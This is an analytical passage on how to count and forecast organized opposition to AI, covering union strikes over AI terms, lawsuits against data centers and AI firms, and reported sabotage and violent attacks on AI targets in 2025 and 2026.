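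The video game strike is the clearest case of a strike over AI. When it began in July 2024, the companies said they had reached agreement on 24 of the union's 25 proposals and only AI remained unresolved. The International Screenwriters' Association's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike* describes minimum rates for replicas made from union members' performances. Performers can also withdraw consent for new replica material during a strike, so a company can't use replicas of their voices to continue production without them. According to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI*, pay rose by 15.17 percent immediately, with three further raises of 3 percent. The raises compound to about 26 percent by November 2027.

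Dockworkers stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas on October 1, 2024. They returned after three days with a tentative deal to raise pay by about 62 percent over six years, but talks on automation continued into January, when the two sides reached an agreement without a second strike. A dataset that records only the stoppage would miss the automation settlement, which came three months after work resumed.

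### Hollywood's quiet year

Neither the writers' nor the actors' union struck when their contracts came up for renewal in 2026, although AI could do far more than in 2023. The Associated Press (2026) called the writers' negotiations "surprisingly smooth and quick", and members approved the deal by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the Writers Guild of America's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement With AMPTP* (2026). The guild gave the most prominence to the rescue of its health fund. The contract keeps the 2023 rules on AI and partly addresses their gap on training. Screen Daily reported that studios must tell the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a generative model. The guild can then ask to discuss payment, which is much weaker than a right to refuse.

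The actors obtained stronger terms, this time on "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters that don't copy a particular person. A producer who wants to use one must show that it would add "significant additional value" over both a live actor and a digital replica, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The contract doesn't define that phrase. If the two sides can't agree about a particular production, the union can take the dispute to a neutral arbitrator and seek damages beyond what a human actor would have earned. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) reports that a walkout never seemed likely. About 19 percent of eligible members voted, so the 91 percent approval is weak evidence of how the rest feel.

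Conflict over AI in Hollywood seems to have continued between 2023 and 2026, since both unions still bargained over AI and won new terms. A researcher who counted only strikes would conclude that the conflict had collapsed.

### Hyundai's robots

The largest dispute of 2026 in which AI was a central issue was at Hyundai Motor in South Korea. The company owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas, and plans to use humanoid robots at its US plant in Georgia from 2028 before expanding to other factories. Stan (2026) reported in *Hyundai robot strike* that in June, Hyundai's Korean workers voted 92 percent in favor of authorizing a strike and demanded a veto over the robots. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, described the threatened strike as a way to win job protections.

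Partial walkouts began in late July. On August 21 the union held its first full-day strike in ten years, according to The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor union strikes over wages and retirement age* (2026). The union wanted protection against AI and automation, larger bonuses, and a retirement age above 60. By then the walkouts amounted to 60 hours, or 120 hours of disruption across two shifts, and Hyundai had lost production of about 55,200 vehicles, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026).

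That article puts lost sales at over 2.3 trillion won, while *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) reports Hyundai's own figure as "more than 1 trillion won". The higher figure fits the lost output better because it works out to about $30,000 a vehicle, a plausible price, whereas one trillion won would mean about $13,000.

The settlement includes higher pay and a promise to share information about new technologies. Hyundai will also add 500 technical workers at its Korean plants over two years. The reported terms do not give the union a veto. The majority for the deal was much narrower than in Hollywood. On August 31, 61.55 percent of the 31,166 people who voted approved it, according to *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) in 헤럴드경제 미주판, the US edition of a Korean business newspaper.

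The Hyundai union struck before any humanoid robot had reached a Korean production line. This counts against a forecast based on Gurr's theory if the forecast predicts strikes only after jobs are lost. Hyundai also expected to miss its global sales target, so the strike doesn't fit well with Tilly's link between strikes and economic expansion either. The strike's timing follows the annual wage talks more closely than either theory would suggest.

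### Which strikes are about AI?

A keyword search would find Hyundai's strike under "robot" in one headline and "wages and retirement age" in another. It would also find disputes unrelated to AI. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) reported that about 14,000 security officers who guard the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies authorized a strike in September 2026. The officers work for staffing agencies, and AI wasn't among their reported demands.

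A strike's legal label can also hide what the strike is about. The guards authorized an "unfair-labor-practice" strike, which protests alleged lawbreaking by the employer. US employers may permanently replace workers who strike over pay or conditions, but not those who strike over an unfair labor practice. Unions therefore have a reason to use that label whenever they can, even if workers also have other complaints.

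The 24-hour strike at the University of Sydney on October 22, 2026 is a more typical case. NTEU NSW's statement *University of Sydney Staff on Strike as Management Drags Feet* (2026) lists AI protections alongside job security, pay and protection during reorganizations. A coder who counts any strike with an AI demand would include this one, but a coder who counts only strikes mainly caused by AI probably wouldn't.

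A good dataset would record separately whether workers made a demand about AI, whether it was still unresolved when the strike began, and whether the settlement addressed it. The video game strike would be coded yes on all three, Sydney yes on the first two, and the guards no on the first.

### What determines the timing

Johnnie Kallas, who directs the Labor Action Tracker, told Ciciora that changes in the annual number of strikers mostly reflect which large contracts expire that year. Most US union contracts contain a no-strike clause, so workers wait until the contract expires to strike. In 2023, contracts covering about 150,000 autoworkers and 175,000 actors and writers expired. Both groups went on strike, but only about 50,000 of the autoworkers took part.

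Contract expiration dates are unusually useful for forecasting strikes. The new writers' contract runs until May 1, 2030, and the dockworkers' until September 30 of that year. Neither group is likely to strike before its contract expires, however quickly AI improves, so a strike by writers is more likely in 2030 than in 2028.

Unions can also coordinate when their contracts expire. The United Auto Workers has urged other unions to choose dates around May 1, 2028, so that they can strike together. If many do, strikes that year won't be independent events. The same is true of the data center protests that one organization scheduled for July 18, 2026.

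Tilly's link between strikes and a strong economy seems to fit 2023 better. Harry Katz, a professor of collective bargaining at Cornell, told Good Morning America that low unemployment had shifted bargaining power to labor that year. In the same report, the economist Daron Acemoglu said that labor shortages also push companies to automate. Low unemployment can therefore lead companies to adopt more AI while also strengthening workers' ability to strike over it. In an earlier case of new technology, strikes in Sweden rose where electricity spread, mainly because workers wanted better terms. However, John Kennan found in his work on US manufacturing in the 1980s that strikes tended to be longer when the economy was weak, so a forecast of days lost could move in the opposite direction from a forecast of the number of strikes.

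The law can affect strikes as much as the economy does. Federal employees in the United States may not strike, and many states forbid strikes by their own workers. Australian law protects strikes only during bargaining for a new agreement, which is when the Sydney staff walked out. In March 2026, a new South Korean law widened the permitted grounds for a strike to include management decisions that affect working conditions. This may make it easier to strike over robots, although Hyundai's workers could also strike over their ordinary pay demands.

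### Why don't both sides settle first?

The economist John Hicks noticed in the 1930s that strikes are hard to explain if both sides are rational, a puzzle economists call the Hicks paradox. Suppose a strike would cost a company $20 million in profit and its workers $10 million in pay, and would end with a contract that transfers $50 million from the company to the workers. The company would be $70 million worse off, and the workers $40 million better off. Both would do better to sign a contract on the first day that transfers between $40 million and $70 million.

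One common answer is that each side knows things the other doesn't. A company may know how many jobs it plans to automate, while the union can only guess. If the company says that an AI clause would ruin it, the union can't tell whether this is true, but a company that endures a long strike shows that it highly values the freedom to automate. On this account, a rule that forces employers to disclose their automation plans could reduce strikes. Hyundai's promise to share information could do the same, provided the union can trust what the company tells it.

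In 1969, Orley Ashenfelter and George Johnson proposed another explanation for strikes. In their account, union leaders often know what they can get, but members expect more and would punish leaders who settled for less. A strike lowers the members' expectations until they will accept a deal. This could matter for AI because leaders and members don't always agree about it. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that some American union leaders who embrace AI face resistance from their members.

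AI also makes it harder to agree on what a clause is worth. Studios and actors negotiating in 2026 had to value terms that would apply until 2030, and they could easily have disagreed widely about how good synthetic performers would be by then. Because the phrase "significant additional value" was left undefined, neither side had to accept the other's forecast. An arbitrator can decide what the phrase means later, when everyone can see what the technology does.

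Hollywood's labor peace in 2026 fits the information theory, since the long strikes of 2023 had shown each side what the other would endure. It also fits the simpler explanation that people who are short of work have less to gain from striking. The president of the writers' union spoke of "industry contraction". The record doesn't show which mattered more.

### Why the most exposed workers may strike least

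About 90 percent of US workers have no union, and they account for roughly a quarter of the strikes in the Labor Action Tracker. Per worker, strikes are therefore about 27 times as common among union members:

(75 / 10) ÷ (25 / 90) = 27

Strikes by nonunion workers are also smaller, so the gap in the number of strikers is even wider. Many of the jobs that current AI does well, such as customer support, translation and programming, are in sectors where few Americans have unions. Freelancers who jointly refuse work can also violate antitrust law, because they are self-employed.

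Exposure to AI can also weaken a strike directly. Workers strike to deprive the employer of labor, which hurts the employer less if software can already do much of the job. A walkout might also persuade the employer to switch sooner. This suggests that workers have the most leverage while AI threatens their jobs but can't yet do them, as with Hyundai's assembly workers. Their leverage may fall later even as their anger rises, so strike counts could drop while surveys show workers becoming more fearful.

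Some workers exposed to AI never get an obvious moment to act. At Yale University, a union of nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers says AI is shrinking its workforce without mass layoffs, which it calls "passive automation" (Deminne, 2026, *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs*). If an employer leaves jobs empty when people quit, nobody receives a dismissal notice that colleagues might organize around.

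Some workers organize even though their jobs are exposed to AI. Screenwriters do work that language models can imitate, yet their union is strong enough to stop production. Mitbestimmungsportal's *US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech* describes American technology workers forming and joining unions in response to AI. If enough succeed, strikes over AI could become more common even if nobody's opinion of AI changes. But a new union must win recognition and then negotiate a contract, so any effect on strike records could take years to appear.

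### A forecast with invented numbers

A simple forecast of strikes over AI multiplies three inputs:

Expected strikes = contracts expiring × chance AI is a live issue × chance of a strike if it is

Suppose 400 union contracts expire next year, AI is a live issue in 25 percent of the negotiations, and 4 percent of those end in a strike. The expected number of these strikes is 400 × 0.25 × 0.04, or 4. The table changes one input at a time, again with invented values.

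| Change | Calculation | Expected strikes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 × 0.25 × 0.04 | 4 |
| 600 contracts expire | 600 × 0.25 × 0.04 | 6 |
| AI is a live issue in half | 400 × 0.50 × 0.04 | 8 |
| Only 1 percent end in a strike | 400 × 0.25 × 0.01 | 1 |
| 10 percent end in a strike | 400 × 0.25 × 0.10 | 10 |

A forecaster can often look up the number of contracts in advance, and unions' opening proposals give some idea of how often AI is an issue. The chance of a strike is the hardest input to estimate because strikes over AI have been rare. A plausible range for that chance is 1 to 10 percent, which gives a forecast of one to ten strikes, and better data on the other inputs won't narrow the forecast much.

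Multiplying averages can give a misleading forecast if the inputs are related. Suppose 100 of the 400 contracts are in media, where AI is an issue in 70 percent of talks and 10 percent of those lead to a strike. In the other 300, the figures are 10 percent and 2 percent. The averages across all 400 contracts are still 25 percent and 4 percent, but calculating each group separately gives 7 strikes in media and 0.6 elsewhere. The total of 7.6 is nearly twice the original forecast of 4, because AI comes up most often where strikes are most likely.

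AI is an issue in these strikes but did not necessarily cause them. If 3 percent of the same negotiations would have ended in a strike anyway, AI adds only one percentage point, or one of the original four strikes.

The forecast also depends on who will do the counting. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics listed about one stoppage for every ten in the tracker. If that ratio held for AI disputes, four strikes would put an average of 0.4 on the bureau's list. Assuming that they occur independently, the chance of at least one would be

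1 − e⁻⁰·⁴ ≈ 33 percent

Two forecasters could therefore agree completely about what workers will do and still give very different probabilities, if one expects to resolve the question with the bureau's list and the other with the tracker.

### Opposition that never becomes a stoppage

Strike votes are the easiest near misses to collect. Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor, Kia, GM Korea on verge of strike* that unions at Kia and GM Korea were also moving toward a strike in July 2026 amid stalled wage talks. A strike vote is a useful warning, but unions also hold votes to gain leverage in negotiations they expect to settle, so counting every vote as a likely strike would badly overpredict strikes. A forecaster needs the share of past votes that led to a walkout, preferably for the same union.

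Public records can also capture demonstrations held during bargaining. *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026) includes a photograph of New York Times Guild members rallying outside the newspaper's offices in May 2026 for stronger AI protections, higher pay and other demands. The rally could appear in a protest dataset but not in a strike dataset, so researchers need both for a full picture of a single labor dispute.

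Contract clauses are harder to count. They range from the Hollywood rules on replicas to Canadian attempts to limit "algorithmic management", in which software assigns or evaluates work. Wexler (2026) discusses algorithmic management in *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI*. Researchers could code clauses from contracts filed with governments or published by unions, but they would have to distinguish a right to information from a right to refuse. Coding both as an "AI clause" would put Hyundai's settlement in the same category as the writers' ban on AI-written scripts.

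Once a union contract includes a clause on AI, disputes about it usually go to a grievance procedure or an arbitrator, and many of those decisions never become public. A union could win five arbitrations over AI and still appear inactive in the strike record. This is likely under the actors' contract, which sends disagreements over synthetic performers to arbitration during the four years when a strike would be difficult.

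Quiet refusal to use AI leaves almost no record. An employee may ignore a company's chatbot, or use it once to satisfy a manager and then do the work by hand. This is organized opposition only if a team agrees to do it. From outside, individual and coordinated refusal look the same, and both look like the result of a lack of training or a bad product. Company records of how often employees open an AI tool would show low use but not the reason for it. Interviews could reveal the reason, but only if workers trust the interviewer not to tell their boss.

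## Lawsuits as a form of opposition

Lawsuits leave a dated record of who is suing, whom they are suing and what they want, while employees who quietly refuse to use an AI tool leave almost no record. Lawsuits also don't need a crowd. Most people in Granovetter's model wait for others before they act, but a single plaintiff with a lawyer and the right kind of complaint can hold up a project worth billions of dollars.

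### What a plaintiff needs

Plaintiffs must have standing, the legal right to bring a case. Raphael (2026) explains for the Virginia Court of Appeals, in *Board of County Supervisors v. Oak Valley Homeowners Association*, that neighbors who challenge a zoning decision must own or occupy property close to the site and face a harm that the general public doesn't share. The case concerned the Digital Gateway, a data center campus planned for Prince William County. One plaintiff lived 130 feet from the site, another kept 25 beehives, and a third feared that the noise would disturb his polo horses. The county had approved the campus in three separate rezonings, so at least one plaintiff needed standing for each. Only one, who lived 986 feet away, had it for the southern part.

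*Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Williams Mullen, says developers should assume after the Digital Gateway ruling that opponents of a big rezoning will have standing to sue. People who fear extinction from AI have a much weaker claim to standing, because the harm they expect would fall on everybody. That probably helps explain why groups such as PauseAI march more than they sue.

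Lawyers cost money, so donors and nonprofit law firms partly determine who can sue, as McCarthy and Zald would expect. Earthjustice, an environmental law organization, represents its clients for free. Derrick Pacheco, a resident of Las Cruces, New Mexico, had no lawyer when he sued over Project Jupiter, a data center campus for Oracle and OpenAI. He used ChatGPT to write the complaint, and in June 2026 a judge dismissed it for the second time, according to Western Water's *New Mexico judge dismisses Jupiter data center suit* (2026). KSFR's *New Mexico judge dismisses Project Jupiter data center lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge had already told him to "go get a lawyer".

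Timing also matters in these lawsuits. Virginians have 30 days to challenge a decision on the grounds that the public notice was faulty. Under the federal Clean Air Act, people who want to sue a polluter must give notice and then wait 60 days. Winning achieves little once the building is running, so opponents need a court that can order a halt while the case continues.

A complaint usually shows whether the plaintiff wants to stop a deployment, receive payment, or both. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, wants both from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over the gas turbines that power its Colossus 2 data center. It has asked a court to shut down turbines that lack permits and to impose penalties of up to $124,400 a day (Bloomberg Government, *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*, 2026). A full year at that rate would cost about $45 million. A company in a hurry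 to train its next model might pay that, so the shutdown request matters far more to the deployment.

### The Digital Gateway

The Digital Gateway would have put as many as 37 data centers beside the Manassas battlefield. Neighbors first sued in 2022 over a change to the county's land-use plan, and lost. A mistake in advertising the public hearing on the project's rezonings gave them a second chance. In November 2023 the county clerk asked *The Washington Post* to run the notice but missed the deadline to confirm the order. The county ran later advertisements and kept the hearing date, although a lawyer for some of the neighbors threatened to sue. On December 13, after a 27-hour meeting, the board approved the rezonings four to three.

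According to American Battlefield Trust's *Stop the Prince William Digital Gateway and Protect Manassas Battlefield*, the trust filed its own suit on January 12, 2024, the last of the 30 days. A judge dismissed one of the two main cases that October, blaming the newspaper for the missing advertisement. In the other case, a second judge blamed the county and declared the rezonings void in August 2025. Because the two judges disagreed about the same emails, a forecaster should be wary of giving any single ruling a probability near 0 or 100 percent.

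The Court of Appeals kept a ban on construction in place during the appeal and upheld the second judge's decision on March 31, 2026. The county then withdrew from the case after spending $1.72 million on its defense, according to InsideNoVa's *Prince William Co. withdraws from Digital Gateway lawsuit, reversing course from 2023* (2026). On July 2 the last developer, QTS, dropped its appeal and ended the project, according to InsideNoVa's *Digital Gateway data center project dies after final developer withdraws appeal*.

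The lawsuit clearly delayed the project, but it may not have ended it alone. A county can repair a faulty notice by advertising properly and voting again. But by 2026 the board had turned against the project. Days after QTS gave up, the board refused to rezone land for another huge campus nearby, according to E&E News' *Two stunning defeats shake Virginia's data center capital*. The ruling probably mattered so much because it returned the decision to a board that no longer wanted to approve the project. The 2022 change to the land-use plan still stands, as All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future* (2026) notes, so a future board could try again.

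### Project Jupiter and the xAI turbines

Opponents of Project Jupiter have filed more suits with less effect. Residents held up signs at a county commissioners' meeting in August 2025. The commissioners approved $165 billion in bonds for the project in September, and two employees of a community organization sued in October. A court let their case proceed, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Judge*. By June 2026 at least four suits were pending, and Michigan Public's *Worries over water* (2026) reports that the data center was already under construction.

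The opponents' biggest success came that August, when the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the project's air permit proceedings and a permit for a water well. Environmental groups had petitioned for both orders, alleging a lack of due process (Utah Public Radio, *New Mexico pressed pause*, 2026). On September 1 the court unanimously refused the developers' request to resume part of the air permit proceedings (Bowling, *New Mexico's top court denies Project Jupiter request*, 2026). On September 17 it unanimously rejected both of the groups' challenges (KUNM, *FRI*, 2026). The pause lasted less than seven weeks and interrupted the site's access to groundwater, but the project remained under construction. The court has restored that access (Kinsey, *Water can flow again for construction of massive Project Jupiter data center*, 2026).

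In the xAI case, the company added turbines while the court considered the complaint. The turbines are in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis. The NAACP gave notice of its lawsuit on February 13, 2026, and filed it 60 days later, on April 14. Between those dates, state regulators approved a permit for 41 turbines, which the NAACP and two other groups appealed separately, according to *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline from the Southern Environmental Law Center. The lawsuit concerned 27 turbines that xAI was running without a permit. Gizmodo's *xAI Got Sued Over Its Gas Turbines* reports that there were 46 by May.

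xAI argued that private citizens can't constitutionally enforce the Clean Air Act, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). If judges accepted that argument, opponents of data center pollution would lose one of their main routes to court. Judge Debra Brown rejected it on October 30 and let the case continue, without deciding whether xAI had broken the law. xAI has also asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, telling it that the military relies on the company's Grok model for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The NAACP had requested an immediate shutdown in May. In late November, the case history in Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* still listed no ruling on that request.

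The timing of construction may explain much of the difference between these cases. Judges in Virginia voided the developers' permission before construction began. In New Mexico and Mississippi, the companies were already building or running equipment while the courts considered the complaints. Three prominent cases can't establish a rule, but a forecaster should check whether a developer has broken ground before giving much weight to a lawsuit.

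### The authors' case against Anthropic

In August 2024 three writers, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, for copying their books without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, the doctrine in US law that allows some copying without the owner's consent. But he said fair use didn't cover the pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library.

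The second finding exposed Anthropic to damages that US copyright law sets at $750 to $150,000 a work in most such cases, with the top of the range for willful infringement. For the roughly 480,000 books in the eventual settlement, the total would be between $360 million and $72 billion. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files.

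The settlement raised the cost of Claude's training data but didn't restrict Claude's deployment. Anthropic didn't have to withdraw or retrain its models, and Alsup's ruling left it free to train on books it had bought. It could also afford to pay, having announced $13 billion in new investment three days before the size of the settlement became public. The authors still won payment, one of the things many of them had demanded.

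US courts are converging on a rough rule that favors companies that acquired their training data lawfully and penalizes the use of pirated copies, according to the law firm Jones Walker. A company can comply by buying the books it trains on. Suits over what a model produces, such as Disney's 2025 case against the image generator Midjourney, could affect deployment more, because a defendant that loses might have to block some of its product's output.

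The Anthropic case is also awkward to code as organized opposition because it was a class action, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Most of the authors it covered had not coordinated with anyone, and some may not have objected to AI. A dataset should therefore record one lawsuit and its named plaintiffs rather than hundreds of thousands of opponents.

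### What litigation databases count

*DAIL*, the AI litigation database of George Washington University's Ethical Tech Initiative, tracks cases from the first complaint because published decisions can come a year or two later. It covers subjects from hiring algorithms to accidents involving autonomous vehicles, and includes some cases that may not directly involve AI.

Narrower counts show rapid growth. Federal district courts received 22 AI-related cases in 2024 and 94 in 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *News AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026), which summarizes a legal publisher's tally. OpenAI was a defendant in 71 of the 168 cases filed from 2022 to early 2026. The consulting firm J.S. Held, which also covers other jurisdictions, counted 42 new suits in the second quarter of 2026. Its *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026) calls this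 a 35 percent increase, which implies about 31 in the first quarter.

Nobody appears to have published the share of AI lawsuits that organized groups brought. The closest figures come from an anonymous post on The AI Beacon that sorts 49 cases from the George Washington database by type of plaintiff. Authors brought 19 of them and news or media publishers brought 12, together 63 percent. But a publisher that sues over its own articles is a company protecting its property, and the post doesn't explain how its author chose the 49 cases.

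Case totals can also overstate opposition by including cases that involve AI but don't reflect opposition to it, such as when a judge disciplines a lawyer for citing precedents that a chatbot invented. In a set of 500 cases described in the Press Council of South Africa's *Beyond regulation*, the largest category, with 92 cases, concerns the legal profession.

AI databases can also miss the lawsuits that do the most to stop deployments. The Digital Gateway case was decided on the issue of newspaper advertisements, so a search for AI disputes could easily miss it. Searching case names for the developers QTS and Compass would not help either, because the rezoning applicants were firms called GW Acquisition and H&H Capital Acquisitions. A researcher would have to get applicants' names from planning records and search for them in local court dockets.

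### When developers sue

Local governments also face lawsuits when they reject proposed projects. Key (2026) reported in December 2026, in *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications*, that two companies had sued the Virginia county and its board for turning down their separate applications. A developer can win such a dispute without a judgment. After Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone land for a data center in September 2025, the developer sued, and the township soon settled on terms that let the project proceed.

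These suits mean that a project counted as blocked may still go ahead. They may also discourage some refusals, since a small township can't easily spend what Prince William County spent on lawyers. A researcher could test this by comparing votes in neighboring townships before and after a developer sues one of them.

### Do lawsuits replace protest?

Opponents in all three data center disputes took part in public meetings before they sued. Prince William's board heard more than 17 hours of public comment before its vote. In New Mexico, residents brought signs to a meeting a month before the commissioners approved the bonds. In Mississippi, the president of the county's NAACP branch has organized residents alongside the litigation, according to Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*. Prince William residents were still active after two and a half years in court,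 when a hearing on the neighboring campus drew more than 100 comments.

The sequences suggest that lawsuits accompany other forms of opposition, at least in big disputes. They can't show whether people would have protested more without a lawsuit. Reporters are also less likely to notice a homeowner who sues without attending a meeting.

The law can also push people toward one tactic or the other. The trial judge in the Digital Gateway case thought that neighbors who knew about the hearing or spoke at it had lost the right to complain about the advertisements. Under that view, residents who attended a hearing could lose the chance to sue later. The Court of Appeals disagreed, so Virginians can now attend a hearing and still sue.

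### Court filings as an early signal

Lawyers often announce a suit before they file it. The NAACP gave 60 days' warning by letter, and Prince William's board began its public hearing by going into closed session to discuss "probable litigation". To estimate the probability of a suit from such signals, a forecaster would need to know how often no suit follows, because some companies comply or settle after receiving a notice.

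Filing deadlines are easier to use. Suppose opponents challenge 40 of every 100 data center rezonings in a state with a 30-day limit, and half of them wait until the last five days (both figures are invented). When 25 days have passed without a suit, 80 of the 100 rezonings remain unchallenged, and opponents will still sue over 20 of them. The chance of a suit has therefore fallen from 40 percent to

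20 / 80 = 25 percent

After day 30, the probability is close to zero for any claim with that deadline, so a forecaster who kept using 40 percent would make a large and avoidable error.

A lawsuit predicts a project's delay better than its defeat. The Digital Gateway project ended almost 30 months after its opponents sued in January 2024, so a forecast for the next six months should mostly depend on whether a court is likely to order a halt in that time. Even a halt may be a poor predictor of the final result, as the New Mexico Supreme Court's reversal showed. Past cases can also become a poor guide when legislators change the rules. Virginia has since dropped one of the rules that Prince William County broke, which required six days between the two advertisements.

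## Sabotage and violence against AI targets

The record of sabotage and violence against AI targets comes mostly from police, prosecutors and anonymous messages claiming responsibility, because the attackers usually hide their names. Prosecutors describe suspects before a jury has heard the evidence, and groups can claim attacks they didn't carry out. An attack by one person acting alone doesn't count as organized opposition here because nobody coordinated it, but it matters for any forecast of escalation.

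Nobody keeps a full count of attacks on AI targets. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026), an analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), notes that existing databases often put attacks on technology under broader headings such as "anarchist" or "right-wing". The table lists the better-documented incidents of the year to November 2026.

| Date | Target | Who acted, as far as is known |
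|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Data center building site, Meudon, France | Anarchist cell |
| January 2026 | Power cables, Berlin | Anarchist network |
| April 6, 2026 | City councilor's home, Indianapolis | Unknown |
| April 7, 2026 | Building site of a technology center, Pisa, Italy | Anarchist cell |
| April 10, 2026 | Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters, San Francisco | One man charged |
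| April 12, 2026 | Possible gunfire near Altman's home | Two people arrested, no motive given |
| June 2026 | Sports event at the White House (foiled plot) | Plot with several motives |
| September 2026 | Two AI buildings, Montreal | About ten people |
| November 2026 | Microsoft building site, Amsterdam | Several hundred protesters |

### San Francisco and Indianapolis

Early on April 10, a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, had traveled from Texas to kill Altman (US Department of Justice, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) reports that a driveway gate caught fire and no one was injured. Villalobos also reports that about 80 minutes later, Moreno-Gama struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters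 with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police found him carrying a document that urged others to attack AI executives and discussed "our impending extinction".

Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). If so, the attack is weaker evidence of what people who fear AI are prepared to do, although a person can be ill and also have a political motive.

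The suspect in the OpenAI firebomb attack may not have acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout two days before the attack. One phone call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but a careful coder would leave the "lone actor" field open until the trial.

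There is no good reason yet to count the possible gunfire two days later as an attack over AI. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) describes a car passing a residence, two arrests and three seized guns, but gives no motive.

Somebody fired 13 bullets into the home of Indianapolis councilor Ron Gibson, who had supported a data center in a residential neighborhood, and left a note reading "no data centers" (The Soufan Center, *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate*, 2026). Lubrano groups this shooting with attacks by individuals who have no ties to a network. That seems premature, because his account names no suspect and the note could have come from one person or several.

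The National reports that the Justice Department listed opposition to AI data centers among several motives for a foiled plan to attack a martial arts event at the White House in June.

### Cells and small groups

The Meudon fire is a clearer case of organized sabotage. An anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at an Equinix data center and accused the company of helping with mass surveillance and the war in Gaza. In January, the Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network, cut power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses in Berlin and said it was acting against the fossil fuel industry and AI's demand for electricity. The cell that attacked the site in Pisa objected to links between research and war. Lubrano is the source for all three cases and relies partly on the attackers' own writings.

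The Vulkangruppe has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011, a little under one a year. If that rate continued and the attacks were independent, the chance of another within six months would be about 35 percent (1 − e⁻⁰·⁴³). But these attacks hit railways, power lines and a Tesla factory, and the first came long before most people had heard of generative AI, so it would be a mistake to count all 13 as opposition to AI.

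In September, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, Quebec's AI institute, in Montreal. Somebody also vandalized an AI company's building nearby. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the vandalism as a microcosm of popular feeling against AI, but the actions of about ten people can't show how the public feels. The police statement it quotes mentions broken windows and graffiti, so someone coding the incident from the headline would record something more serious than the police described.

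### Crowds, building sites and robotaxis

On November 6, several hundred activists answered a call for protests across Europe by occupying the site of a planned Microsoft data center in Amsterdam, according to Digital Journal's *Dutch activists invade site of Microsoft's planned data centre* (2026). *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm* (Turki, 2026) describes the groups behind the protests as very diverse but united in demanding a moratorium on new large data centers.

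Police arrested between 150 and 200 people at a Microsoft data center protest on suspicion of trespassing. They said they had first seized break-in tools and let the protesters go on to demonstrate peacefully, but that some then forced their way in. Police also reported damage and suspected stolen goods, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*. If violence were measured by arrests, this would be by far the most violent event in the table, although most of those arrested may only have trespassed on a building site.

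In San Francisco, activists have stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, which does no lasting damage. The Soufan Center calls this an established protest tactic. Arson is rarer. A crowd burned a Waymo car in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024, and people burned several more in Los Angeles during protests over immigration raids in June 2025. Nobody has shown that the people in Los Angeles cared about self-driving technology. Robotaxis may be the easiest cars to burn because they have no driver to defend them and can't leave when people surround them.

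### Closed channels and easy targets

In April 2026 Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, published a theory of why AI might provoke violence. He argues that attacks become more likely when people think a technology does concentrated harm, official ways to object seem closed, and there is an obvious person or thing to blame. AI often makes it hard to know whom to blame. When software helps to refuse a benefit claim, designers, managers and officials share the decision, so the claimant can't identify one person who made it. Veilleux-Lepage calls this the accountability gap, and he expects people to direct their anger at identifiable targets instead, such as a chief executive or a data center. Because AI spreads faster than courts and regulators respond, he thinks more people will conclude that complaining is useless.

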